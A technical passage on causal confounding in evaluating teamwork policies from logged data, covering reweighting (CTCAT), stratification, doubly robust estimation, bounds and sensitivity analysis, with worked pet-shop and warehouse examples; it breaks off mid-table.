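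The result is also limited to probabilities conditional on what the agent observed, and does not extend to averages that leave those observations out. An agent that pools its episodes by partner type can therefore be in the same position as the coach who does not know the athlete's health, even though all the data are its own.

Pooling several policies can make the observed averages misleading even if the agent never sees who its partner is. Suppose the warehouse agent runs policy A throughout January, when the new robot works 80% of the shifts, and policy B throughout February, when the new robot works 20%. Its log will show success rates of 70% and 50%, the same misleading totals as before, although neither the agent nor a supervisor ever matched a policy to a partner. The month is the common cause, since it determined both the policy and the mix of partners. Schulte and Poupart exclude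 this case by assuming that the environment's probabilities stay fixed over time. Switching between the policies at random within each month would fix the comparison, but conditioning on the month in the existing log would not, because each month contains only one policy.

Observation-equivalence fails when the evaluator sees less than the agent did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) measures the resulting error in a simulated engine-replacement problem. In each period the engine has one of two equally likely grades. If the operator keeps a low-mileage engine, it has a 30% chance of degrading if it is of the first grade and a 70% chance if it is of the second. The operator sees the grade and keeps the first kind 25% of the time and the second kind 75% of the time. An evaluator who can't see the grades observes that kept engines degrade 60% of the time, but the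 rate would be 50% if the operator kept every engine. The covariance formula gives the same ten-point error when the grade takes the place of the partner.

The error then affects every later period. For a policy of keeping low-mileage engines and replacing high-mileage ones, the true value is 5.34, but the evaluator's formula gives 4.74. Rawat checked this with 20 simulation runs, each with 2,000 sequences of 40 periods, and found an average error of −0.60. When the log included the grade, backdoor adjustment reduced the error to about 0.01, within two standard errors of zero.

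## Estimating the causal value from recorded episodes

Rawat's correction worked because the log recorded the engine's grade. If a log records the partner and policy for every episode, and each episode used one policy throughout, an evaluator can estimate the causal value either by averaging the success rates partner by partner or by weighting some episodes more heavily than others.

### Two routes to the same number

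The first method, stratification, is the calculation already done for Alice's shop, where kittens and adult cats each got a weight of one half.

Epidemiologists call this kind of averaging standardization. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) explains it with 20 imaginary heart patients, 12 of them in critical condition. The investigators gave transplants to 9 of the critical patients and 4 of the other 8. With or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients and one quarter of the others died. Weighting these rates by 0.6 and 0.4, the shares of the two groups, gives a risk of death of 0.5 either way. Without this adjustment, transplants look harmful, because 7 of the 13 patients who received one died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't.

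Reweighting keeps all of a policy's episodes in one pool, but lets each count as more or less than one. The weight of an episode with partner n is

w = p(n | θ) / p(n | π, θ).

In the formula for the observed value, each partner's success rate is multiplied by p(n | π, θ). Multiplying by w as well cancels that term and leaves p(n | θ), as in the causal value. Bayes' rule gives the weight another form,

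w = p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ),

which is one divided by the relative propensity λ(n) from the previous section.

In the pet shop, kittens make up half of all stays but a quarter of those under π₁, so their weight is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Adults make up three quarters of the stays under π₁, so their weight is 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. For π₂, kittens have weight 2/3 and adults have weight 2.

| | Stays | Successes | Weight | Weighted stays | Weighted successes |
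|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁, kittens | 250 | 75 | 2 | 500 | 150 |
| π₁, adults | 750 | 525 | 2/3 | 500 | 350 |
| π₂, kittens | 750 | 300 | 2/3 | 500 | 200 |
| π₂, adults | 250 | 200 | 2 | 500 | 400 |

Policy π₁ now has 500 successes in 1,000 weighted stays and π₂ has 600 in 1,000. These values match the stratification results exactly because both calculations use the same counts. The results can differ slightly if the weights come from another source, such as the known bias of a coin that Alice tossed to choose a policy.

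### CTCAT

Xing and colleagues state the reweighted formula as their Theorem 4.3:

p̂(y | π, θ) = Σₙ p(y | π, n) · p(n | π, θ) · p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ).

Their method, CTCAT (Controlling Type Confounding in Ad hoc Teamwork), applies this weight while an agent learns. The version that Xing and colleagues give as Algorithm 1 builds on Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimated value, called a Q-value, for each available choice. After each trial, the learner moves the Q-value of its choice a small step toward the reward it received. In Alice's case the choices are the two policies. CTCAT processes a stream of records, each with a partner, a policy and an outcome, and repeats four steps:

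1. Update two sets of counts: how often the agent has used each policy with this type, and how often with this particular partner.
2. Use the counts to estimate p(π | θ) and p(π | n, θ).
3. Multiply the reward r by their ratio to get the corrected reward r̂ = r · p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ).
4. Update the Q-value with r̂ instead of r.

Once the counts have settled, a success under π₁ earns a corrected reward of 2 with a kitten and 2/3 with an adult. The average corrected reward for π₁ is (75 × 2 + 525 × 2/3) / 1,000 = 0.5. An ordinary Q-learner would settle near the observed value of 0.6.

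Multiplying the reward can make the Q-value unstable. Suppose Alice scored failures as 10 and successes as 11, instead of 0 and 1. The better policy would still be the same, but the corrected rewards for π₁ would be 20 or 22 for kittens and about 6.7 or 7.3 for adults. They would still average to the right value, 10.5, but the Q-value would jump up and down with the age of the latest cat. It seems safer to subtract a typical reward before applying the correction.

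### The stabilized weight in epidemiology

Epidemiologists had been using CTCAT's weight for more than twenty years. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) considers patients whose health influences which treatment they get. The basic method, inverse probability weighting, gives each patient a weight of 1 / p(A | L), where A is the treatment the patient received and L is the patient's recorded characteristics. The "stabilized" weight is p(A) / p(A | L). Within one type, replacing the treatment with the policy and the characteristics with the partner gives CTCAT's weight, p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ).

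Robins and colleagues describe the weighted data as a pseudopopulation, in which a patient with a weight of 4 appears four times. In this pseudopopulation, treatment does not depend on the recorded characteristics, so a simple comparison of averages is enough. With the basic weights, each kitten stay under π₁ counts four times and each adult stay 4/3 times. Alice's 1,000 stays under π₁ then represent all 2,000 cats, with 1,000 successes, and the success rate is again 0.5.

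The numerator p(A) therefore makes no difference when one estimates a separate average for each treatment and divides by the total weight. Robins and colleagues recommend stabilized weights for models that impose a pattern on the results, such as a steady trend across 16 doses of a drug. Stabilized weights usually make the estimates from such models less variable.

CTCAT does need the numerator, because it multiplies rewards without dividing by the total weight. With the basic weights, the Q-value of π₁ would settle at 1.0 instead of 0.5. The Q-value of a policy that Alice used in only a tenth of all stays would be ten times too high.

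### What Bayes' rule contributes

Xing and colleagues switch to the second form of the weight because they consider p(n | θ) inaccessible. But Alice can count her kittens, and CTCAT already collects the necessary numbers. Calculating the share of kitten stays that used π₁ requires the number of kitten stays, and dividing that number by the number of all stays gives p(kitten | θ). In Alice's case, Bayes' rule therefore only rearranges the same counts.

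The rearrangement helps when many characteristics describe each partner. If Alice recorded every cat's age, weight, breed and number of earlier visits, hardly any two cats would match, and she could not estimate how common each combination is. She could more easily estimate the probability that she chose π₁ for a cat with given characteristics, for instance by logistic regression, because there are only two policies. Zhou and Wodtke (2019), in *Residual Balancing*, show the same equivalence for treatments that vary over time, and point out that when there are many confounders, their distributions are hard to estimate directly. If a program chose the policy at random with known probabilities, Alice does not need to estimate them.

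But an estimated propensity can be wrong, and Zhou and Wodtke warn that weighting is highly sensitive to such errors. One check is whether the groups resemble each other after weighting. *Evaluation and comparison of covariate balance metrics in studies with time-dependent confounding* (Adenyo, Guertin and colleagues, 2024) compares eight measures of this resemblance. A common one is the standardized mean difference, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Values above 0.1 usually count as imbalance. For the share of kittens under Alice's two policies, it is about 1.15 before weighting and zero afterwards. Zero is guaranteed for age because the weights came from the age counts, so Alice would learn more by checking another characteristic, such as breed.

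### Missing and rare pairings

Neither method works without overlap. Suppose Alice had used π₁ for all 1,000 kittens and split the 1,000 adults evenly between the policies. She would have no success rate for π₂ with kittens, so she could not compute the stratified estimate for π₂.

Reweighting is more dangerous because it would still produce a number. The weight for adults under π₂ is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so CTCAT's average corrected reward would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the value π₂ would have if it failed with every kitten. Dividing by the total weight instead gives 0.8, the value π₂ would have if all cats were adults. The causal value of π₂ is 0.6. π₁ would still get its correct value of 0.5, so CTCAT would choose the wrong policy if it used the 0.4 estimate. The weights for π₂ average 0.5, which is a warning sign because with full overlap they average 1 for every policy.

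From this log, Alice can tell only that the value of π₂ lies between 0.4 (if it would fail with every kitten) and 0.9 (if it would succeed with every kitten). She could report that range, restrict the comparison to adults, or try π₂ with some kittens.

Pairings that are rare but not absent allow an estimate, though it may be very imprecise. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 stays under π₂ were with kittens, while kittens still made up half of all cats. Each of the 10 would have a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and one more success among them would raise the estimate by five percentage points. The standard error, treating the half as known, is

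√(0.5² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 + 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 990) ≈ 0.078.

With 500 kittens and 500 adults, it would be 0.014. The lopsided log of 1,000 stays is about as informative as 33 stays split evenly between the two groups.

Stratification has the same problem, because it gives half the total weight to a success rate based on 10 kittens. Robins and colleagues note that when each treatment has its own average, this variability is unavoidable, because it reflects a lack of information in the data. Analysts sometimes truncate extreme weights, which Zhou and Wodtke note improves precision but increases bias. If Alice capped the kittens' weight at 10 and divided by the total weight, the standard error would fall to 0.028. But kittens would make up only a sixth of the weighted stays, so the estimate would center on 0.73 instead of 0.6.

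### Doubly robust estimation

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine a model of the outcomes with a model of how the log's choices came about. For each episode i in the log, whichever policy it used, let m(π, nᵢ) be the predicted success rate of π with that episode's partner. The estimate is the average over all episodes of

m(π, nᵢ) + [1 if episode i used π, otherwise 0] · (yᵢ − m(π, nᵢ)) / p(π | nᵢ, θ).

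The second term uses the episodes that did run under π to correct the predictions. Suppose Alice's model of π₂ predicts 0.5 for kittens, which is too high, and 0.8 for adults, which is right. The predictions average 0.65 over all 2,000 cats. Among the 750 kittens that received π₂, the model predicts 375 successes but there were only 300, a shortfall of 75. Dividing by the propensity of 0.75 scales this up to 100, or 0.05 per cat, so the estimate is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. If instead the predictions are right and the propensities are wrong, the prediction errors add up to zero within each age group, and the estimate is still 0.60. If the prediction for kittens is wrong and the propensity is also wrongly set to 0.5, the estimate is 0.575. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and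 colleagues, 2015) reports that it gave less variable estimates and better policies than earlier techniques. The method has no advantage for Alice's table, where counts supply both models and all the methods agree, and it cannot correct for a confounder that is missing from the log.

### When the choice of policy changes over time

CTCAT's running counts cover all of learning so far, but the agent may change which policy it uses with whom over that time. Suppose kittens and adults are equally common all year, but Alice uses π₁ for 80% of kittens and 20% of adults in spring, and the reverse in summer. By the end of summer, she has used π₁ for half of the cats in each age group, so all of CTCAT's weights are close to 1 and it corrects almost nothing.

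This would be fine for an average over both seasons, because the imbalances cancel. But a Q-learner that updates its estimates by a constant fraction of the error gives most weight to recent rewards. In late summer, four fifths of the cats under π₁ are adults and four fifths of those under π₂ are kittens. The learner's Q-values would therefore be about 0.62 for π₁ and 0.48 for π₂, which puts the policies in the wrong order.

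The remedy is to use the propensity at the time of each choice. In summer, kittens under π₁ then get a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and adults 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which brings the estimate back to 0.5. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) analyzes this approach for algorithms that update their choices after every observation. The log stores the probability of each choice when the algorithm makes it, and the analyst divides by that probability. The paper shows that each weighted observation then has the right expected value given everything that happened before it, however the algorithm has changed.

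Averages computed without those probabilities can also be biased because the agent's choices depend on earlier results, which are partly luck. For example, a policy might succeed half the time with a certain partner, and the agent might try it a second time only if the first attempt succeeds. The recorded success rate is then 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because the agent stops after a first failure, so no later success can offset it, but continues after a first success and may then fail. Stratifying by partner doesn't remove this bias, since it arises even with a single partner.

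A learning agent gradually stops using policies that seem bad, so their recorded probabilities shrink and the weights that come from dividing by those probabilities grow. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, warn that the resulting estimates can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution would suggest. They start from a doubly robust estimate and adjust how much each observation contributes so that no group of observations dominates the variance. Guo and Xu find that some standard algorithms never settle on stable choice probabilities when the algorithm's model of the rewards is wrong, and the usual confidence intervals then fail. Rules whose probabilities change smoothly with the estimated rewards avoid this problem more reliably than rules that always pick the option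 that looks best.

### Choosing the target population

Every estimate so far used the mix of partners in the log. For another mix q(n), stratification averages the same success rates with q(n) as the weights, and reweighting multiplies each episode's outcome by w = q(n) / p(n | π, θ). If nine in ten future cats are kittens, the weights under π₁ become 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 for kittens and 0.1 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13 for adults. The weighted successes are 270 + 70 = 340 out of 1,000, or 0.34, which matches the earlier result from stratification.

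Weighting episodes by CTCAT's ratio p(π | θ) / p(π | n, θ) always estimates a policy's value under the log's own mix of partners. To estimate its value under a deployment mix q(n), the ratio must be multiplied by q(n) / p(n | θ), which requires p(n | θ), the distribution that Xing and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating. The log's mix may also be an accident of data collection, in which case removing the confounding gives a fair comparison for a mix of partners that nobody expects in deployment.

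The choice of target also depends on what the operator will know. *Causal Inference* recommends the average over the whole population when the distinguishing characteristic will be unknown for future cases, for instance because it is expensive to measure. If Alice will know each cat's age, she can choose one policy for kittens and another for adults without that average.

When nobody can predict the mix of partners, an evaluator can compare policies by their worst case. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a policy by its lowest value across a set of environments, which may differ in how often various circumstances occur. If any mix of warehouse robots is possible, a policy's lowest value is its success rate with its hardest partner. This rate is 30% for policy A and 50% for the steadier policy E, so E is the cautious choice.

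## Long interactions and partners that were not recorded

The estimates so far treat each episode as a single choice of policy, which then runs to the end. That is enough to compare policies already in the log, however many moves an episode contains. But an operator may want to evaluate a policy that nobody has run, by combining moves from episodes that ran under other policies. The evaluator then has to adjust for the causes of every action, and some of those causes are results of earlier actions.

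### Adjusting one action at a time

Suppose the warehouse robot makes two choices on each delivery run. It sets off at once or waits, and when it reaches the aisle, it drives through or takes a detour. In the logged runs, a human dispatcher made both choices, knowing which partner was on duty. The same partner is on duty for the whole run.

The evaluator can't adjust for all the confounders in a single set. Whether the aisle is clear or blocked influences both the dispatcher's second choice and the outcome, so the evaluator has to condition on the aisle's state when estimating the effect of the second choice. But the first choice also affects whether the aisle is blocked, since a robot that sets off at once may run into its partner. Conditioning on the aisle's state when estimating the effect of the first choice would therefore remove part of that effect.

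Bareinboim and colleagues handle this with the sequential backdoor condition. For each action, the earlier actions and the information recorded up to that point must block every backdoor path from the action to the outcome. These paths are the ones in a graph where the new policy already controls all later actions, and the condition must hold for every candidate policy. In the warehouse, conditioning on the partner is enough for the first choice, and the second also requires conditioning on the first choice and the aisle.

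If the condition holds, the causal value is a sum over all possible histories:

E[y | do(π)] = Σ E[y | s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H] · ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, a₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁) · πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the i-th of H actions, and sᵢ is the information the policy can use to choose it. The formula keeps the environment's probabilities of producing new information and replaces the dispatcher's action probabilities with the policy's. If there is only one step, with the partner as s₁ and the whole policy as a₁, it reduces to the one-choice formula.

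One example is a policy F that sets off at once, drives through a clear aisle and detours around a blocked one. F's actions don't depend on which partner is on duty, but the evaluator must still include the partner in s₁. The two partners are on duty equally often.

| | New robot | Old robot |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle is clear after setting off at once | 80% | 40% |
| Success after driving through a clear aisle | 90% | 70% |
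| Success after a detour around a blocked aisle | 50% | 40% |

With the new robot, F succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of runs. With the old robot, it succeeds in 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 52%. The causal value is the average of the two, 67%, even if the dispatcher never adopted F as a policy.

### Why the weights become unwieldy

Reweighting also works step by step. Each action has a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability in the log, and a run's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose the dispatcher set off at once on 80% of runs with the new robot and 40% with the old one, and then made the same choice as F at the aisle half the time. A run that agrees with F at both steps gets a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 with the new robot and 1 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 5 with the old one. All other runs get a weight of zero. Two thirds of the agreeing runs were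 with the new robot, so their unweighted success rate is 72%, and weighting corrects it to 67%.

Multiplying the weights leaves few usable runs when episodes are long. If the dispatcher makes the policy's choice half the time at each step, only one run in 1,024 matches the policy for ten steps, and its weight is 1,024. A log of 10,000 runs would contain about ten such runs. Even if the dispatcher makes the policy's choice 90% of the time, only 12% of runs match for 20 steps and 0.5% for 50. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound in which step t can contribute a term proportional to 1/ηᵗ, where η is the smallest probability the log's decision maker gives to any action.

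Dynamic programming avoids the explicit product by starting with the last action and working backward. It calculates the expected outcome of each action in each situation from the values already found for the next step. Bareinboim and colleagues show that it gives the same answer as weighting in principle, and in their two-stage treatment example both methods give the true value, 0.6757. In practice, dynamic programming can be more precise because it can pool runs that began differently but reached the same situation. Pooling is safe only if the description of the situation includes everything from the past that still matters. A partner who stays for the whole episode matters at every step, so the description has to include the partner.

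### Types that the agent infers along the way

When an agent infers its partner's type during the episode, it is tempting to use this guess as the type in the adjustment formula. But the partner's behavior is partly a reaction to the agent, so the guess is partly an effect of the policy:

```
policy  ──→  partner's early behavior  ←──  partner
                        │
                        ↓
                  inferred type
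```

The policy, the partner, and possibly the early behavior also influence the outcome. Conditioning on the inferred type can then go wrong in two ways, even if a coin toss assigned the policies and there was no initial confounding.

Adjusting for a partner label inferred from the interaction can block part of the policy's effect. Suppose there is only one kind of partner, and a shift succeeds 80% of the time without an early stall and 40% of the time with one. Policy A causes an early stall in a quarter of shifts and policy B in three quarters, so A succeeds 70% of the time and B 50%. If the agent labels partners as "smooth" or "stalling" by what happens in the first hour, both policies succeed 80% of the time with "smooth" partners and 40% with "stalling" ones. Adjusting for these labels therefore gives an estimated difference of zero, although the true difference is 20 percentage points.

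Adjusting for the partner's early behavior can also open a false path, because that behavior is a collider, affected by both the policy and the partner. Suppose the policies are equally good and early stalls don't affect the outcome. Under either policy, the new robot succeeds in 80% of shifts and the old one in 40%. Policy A keeps its distance, so the new robot never stalls early and the old one stalls early in half its shifts. Policy B drives close, so the new robot stalls early in half its shifts and the old one in all of them. Each policy runs for 100 shifts with each robot.

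| | Labeled "smooth" | Labeled "stalling" | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 of 150 (67%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Policy B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 80 of 150 (53%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The adjusted figures are wrong here, and the unadjusted totals are right. Adjustment makes policy B look thirteen points better with both inferred types because a partner who runs smoothly despite policy B is certainly the new robot, while one who runs smoothly under policy A may be either type.

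Under the sequential backdoor condition, as Bareinboim and colleagues note, the information used to adjust for an action never descends from that action or a later one. The evaluator can therefore use a partner type that the agent inferred by noon to adjust for the afternoon's actions, but not the morning's. To compare policies over the whole shift, the evaluator needs a label for the partner from before the policy began to act, such as a serial number or a guess from a period in which the agent only watched.

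### When the log does not say who the partner was

A missing partner column does no harm if the agent picked each logged action from its own recorded observations, because its guesses about the partner are then functions of the recorded history. The missing column becomes a problem when the dispatcher or supervisor recognized the partner.

If the warehouse log had no partner column, it would show only the totals, 70% for policy A and 50% for policy B. At least two models would produce this same log. In the original model, B is ten points better with each robot, but the supervisor mostly paired it with the old one. In a second model, the supervisor did the same, but the robots are equally easy to work with, so A succeeds 70% of the time and B 50% with either. The causal values are 55% for A and 65% for B in the first model, and 70% and 50% in the second, so they cannot be identified from this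 log.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) calls a hidden variable of this kind a "global confounder", meaning that it takes its value at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. A "memoryless" confounder takes a fresh value at each step, like an accident during treatment. The distinction matters because much of the theory of long episodes with hidden confounders assumes the memoryless kind.

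### Bounds on the value

Without the partner's identity, the evaluator can still bound a policy's causal value. Policy A ran on half of all shifts and succeeded on 70% of them. If it had also run on the other half, it might have failed every time or succeeded every time. Its causal value therefore lies between 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 85%. For policy B the range is 25% to 75%. These bounds require no assumption about the partner except that the past mix of partners is the one of interest.

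With two policies, the ranges always overlap, because the lower limit for A is at most A's share of the shifts and the upper limit for B is at least that share. So bounds of this kind can rule out extreme values, but they can't show which of two policies is better.

Zhang and Bareinboim's *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* extends the idea to long episodes. When the logged action matches the policy's, their lower bound uses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it assumes the worst possible reward and next state. They test it in a simulated grid where the agent that produced the log could sense the wind but the evaluator can't. Standard methods misestimated the policy's value, while the bounds contained the true values. They prove that the bounds cannot be tighter without further assumptions, but they already assume that the hidden noise is drawn afresh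 at each step, which may be true of the wind but not of which robot is on duty.

For a confounder that persists, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) reports that existing bounds were too conservative for practical use, even with confounding at only one step. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a condition that some persistent confounders meet. The new policy may visit a state more or less often than the logged policy, but the ratio of the two visit frequencies must be the same for every value of the hidden variable. A partner breaks this condition if changing the policy affects the number of blocked aisles more with the old robot than with the new one.

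An evaluator can use the log to help test which case applies. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, hidden confounders are memoryless exactly when the recorded state is Markov, meaning that earlier history doesn't improve predictions of what comes next once the state is known. If a stall in the first aisle predicts a stall in the fifth, even among runs with the same recorded state just before the fifth aisle, the log is missing something that persists.

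### Sensitivity analysis

The widest bounds allow the supervisor to have matched policies to partners perfectly. Sensitivity analysis limits the matching and shows how the result changes as the limit grows. In the marginal sensitivity model, the limit is a parameter, usually written Γ or Λ. It is the largest factor by which the odds of choosing a policy for any particular partner may differ from the overall odds. At Γ = 1, the partner had no influence on the choice. In the original warehouse log, the overall odds of A against B were even, but they were 4 to 1 with the new robot and 1 to 4 with the old one, so the true Γ was 4.

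Because each policy ran on half the shifts, a shift's inverse-propensity weight must lie between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the weights must average 2. To find the lower limit for A, we give successes the least weight these constraints allow. With Γ = 4, successes get a weight of 1.25 and failures get 3.75, so the lower limit is 0.7 × 1.25 / 2, or about 44%.

| Limit on the partner's influence | Policy A | Policy B |
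|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Γ = 5/3 | 60% to 76% | 40% to 60% |
| Γ = 4 | 44% to 81% | 31% to 69% |
| No limit | 35% to 85% | 25% to 75% |

The ranges first touch at Γ = 5/3, which corresponds to a supervisor who uses policy A on between 37.5% and 62.5% of shifts, depending on the kind of partner. An evaluator who is sure that the supervisor's choice of policy depended less on the partner than this can conclude that A is better. In this warehouse the choice depended on the partner much more, and that conclusion would be wrong.

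The conclusion therefore depends on how the evaluator chooses the limit. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls this an unresolved issue that may require knowledge of the field. One of its two suggestions is to measure how strongly a recorded variable influenced the choice of policy, and use that as a guide to the hidden variable's influence. In the warehouse, the evaluator might check how much the odds of policy A varied with the time of day. But the partner may have influenced the supervisor's choices more than the time did, and the log would not show it.

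### Proxies for the partner

Rawat also lists proxies among the remedies for a missing confounder. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the partner but isn't the partner's identity. Suppose a badge reader identifies the robot correctly on 80% of shifts, whatever the policy or outcome. Simply adjusting for the reading gives 66% for policy A and 54% for policy B. This shrinks A's false lead from 20 points to 12 but leaves the policies in the wrong order, because among shifts with the same reading, the robots are still unevenly split between the policies.

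An evaluator who knows the error rate can get a much better estimate from the proxy. Suppose x of the 100 shifts under policy A were with the new robot. The expected number of "new" readings is then 0.8x + 0.2(100 − x). The reader gave 68, so x = 80. Of the 70 successful shifts, 52.4 have a "new" reading on average, and the same calculation gives 64 successes with the new robot. The recovered success rate is 64/80 = 80%, as in the full log. Repeating this for the other combinations gives the correct causal values.

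This requires that, for a given robot, the reader's errors are independent of the policy and the outcome. If a stalled robot is harder to read, the calculation fails. The readings must also distinguish the partners. A reader that was right half the time would be useless, and one only slightly better than guessing would greatly magnify the sampling error. If the error rate is unknown, a second proxy with independent errors can sometimes take its place, but this requires similar assumptions about both proxies.

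Another option is to record the intermediate states through which the policy produces its effect. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses such states when the confounder is unrecorded. The policy's whole effect must pass through them, and the confounder must influence them only through the action. The second condition is hard to defend for a partner who shares the aisles all day.

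### Confounded Pong

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) tests a method based on bounds in video games, including Pong, where the opponent takes the place of the partner. The demonstrator, a strong pre-trained agent, played with the full screen visible. The learners watched its games with part of the screen masked, including the opponent's paddle and the score. According to the paper, the demonstrator tends to aim at the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return the ball. To a learner that can't see the opponent, center shots therefore look better than they are.

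The standard learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. The new method, Causal-DQN, updates the Q-value of the demonstrator's action as usual, but for every other action it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state. Each method trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five training runs. The mask stayed in place during testing.

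| Player | Pong score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator, full screen | 20.8 |
| Causal-DQN, demonstrator's games | 21.0 |
| DQN, demonstrator's games | −20.8 |
| DQN with memory, demonstrator's games | −20.4 |
| DQN, its own masked games | −20.8 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

Causal-DQN won almost every point, while the others lost nearly all of theirs. Across twelve games, it averaged 1.04 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. The DQN that learned from the same games averaged 0.10.

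These scores are good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that confounding caused the other learners to fail. The DQN that played its own games chose actions based only on what it could see, so its data was not confounded, yet it did just as badly. Li and colleagues say that this learner begins to improve after about three million steps, so a short training run explains at least part of its score. They also say that a player does not need the masked information to win. Causal-DQN may have gained instead because its update lowers its value estimate for every action the demonstrator didn't take. This favors the demonstrator's habits, which helps when the demonstrator is an expert. Testing the method on a log from a mediocre player, or training a DQN with the same update and no hidden information, would help separate these explanations.

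### A partner known in the records but not at the time of action

Sometimes the log records who the partner was, but the agent won't know who its partner is when it acts. Policy F was an example, since the evaluator used the partner's identity and the policy did not. Kim and colleagues study this situation, which they call "runtime confounding". Their main examples come from medicine and finance, where a law or a delay may prevent a deployed system from using a variable that influenced past decisions.

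The obvious mistake is to delete the column that the policy can't use. In the delivery example, this would leave a success rate of 72% for policy F instead of 67%, because the dispatcher's preference for setting off early with the new robot would go uncorrected. The right weight at each step has the policy's probability given the reduced information on top and the log's probability given the full information underneath:

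π(aₜ | history without the hidden variables) / p(aₜ | full history).

Kim and colleagues combine these weights with a model of the outcomes to make the estimate doubly robust. They compare this method with one that discards the runtime confounders and with an ideal learner that can use them when it acts. Their simulations have 8,000 episodes of five steps, with 20 variables available to the policy and three that are only in the log. Without confounding, all three methods learned policies of similar value. As the confounding grew, the method that discarded the variables learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The doubly robust method stayed close to the ideal learner.

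In a simulator of Alzheimer's treatment, the correction made little difference to the quality of the learned policies. Knowing the disease subtype when choosing a treatment raised the value by 6.05 on average (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while the other five withheld variables added almost nothing. Correcting the estimate is thus a separate improvement from giving the policy more information. In the warehouse, the operator can learn how good policy F is by adjusting for the partner. A sensor that recognizes the partner could allow a better policy than F, and the operator can use the log to work out whether the sensor would be worth its price.

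Wang and colleagues had already combined live learning with old data whose confounders were only partly recorded. Their agent adjusts the old data with the backdoor formula so that it needs less exploration. But their confounders vary from step to step, and they distinguish this from problems where the context, such as a partner, stays fixed for an episode.

### Private signals on both sides

In the cases so far, only the decision maker who produced the log has acted on hidden information. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, May 2026) extends the analysis to several agents. A Markov game is a standard model in which agents act in a shared, changing state and each collects rewards. In a causal Markov game, each agent also has a private hidden factor that influences which action it is naturally inclined to take, and the same factor can affect everyone's rewards and the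 next state. An agent can't see the factor, but it notices its own inclination, which serves as a private signal.

The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or betray the other, and hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, affect both their instincts and their punishment. The suspects' instincts about the circumstances are always right in one environment and always wrong in the other. If both ignore their instincts, the environments are indistinguishable, and the usual solution of always betraying gives each an average payoff of −1.9. If both follow their instincts, each gets 0 in the first environment and −2.4 in the second. In the second, each can get 0 if both do the opposite of what their instincts suggest.

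In the earlier warehouse example, two models produced the same log but different causal values. Here, every policy that ignores the signals has the same value in both environments, but the environments differ in what happens when agents act naturally. An evaluator who imposes fixed rules on both players would never discover the difference. For a single agent, this means that replacing a person's judgment with a fixed policy can discard useful information, and the best policy may take that judgment as an input.

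Maiti and Bareinboim also give a method for two players who can't see each other's signals. Both first act at random, which breaks the link between signals and actions. The rewards for each pair of actions are then a mixture with one component for each possible signal of the opponent, and the method separates the components if they are distinct enough. After 100,000 random rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy's total stayed near zero over 10,000 further rounds. An opponent that always betrayed lost about 23,000, and one that copied the previous move lost about 35,000.

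The theory assumes that each agent's signal is independent of the others' and drawn anew at every step. A partner's lasting temperament or skill violates this assumption. To handle such a partner, the model would need to carry the hidden factor from one step to the next. The learner could then use the partner's earlier moves as evidence about it.

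## Partners that respond to the policy or are copies of it

The adjustment formula assumes that the policy does not influence which partner it gets or how that partner behaves. But people may choose whom to work with after seeing how an agent behaves, and drivers adapt to cars whose behavior they know. An agent may also be paired with a copy of itself, which changes whenever the agent does. In these cases, adjusting for the partner can remove part of the effect an evaluator wants to measure.

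### One table, two graphs

Suppose the warehouse robot now works with human packers. A shift succeeds 80% of the time with an experienced packer and 40% of the time with a new one, whichever policy the robot runs.

| | Experienced packer | New packer | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
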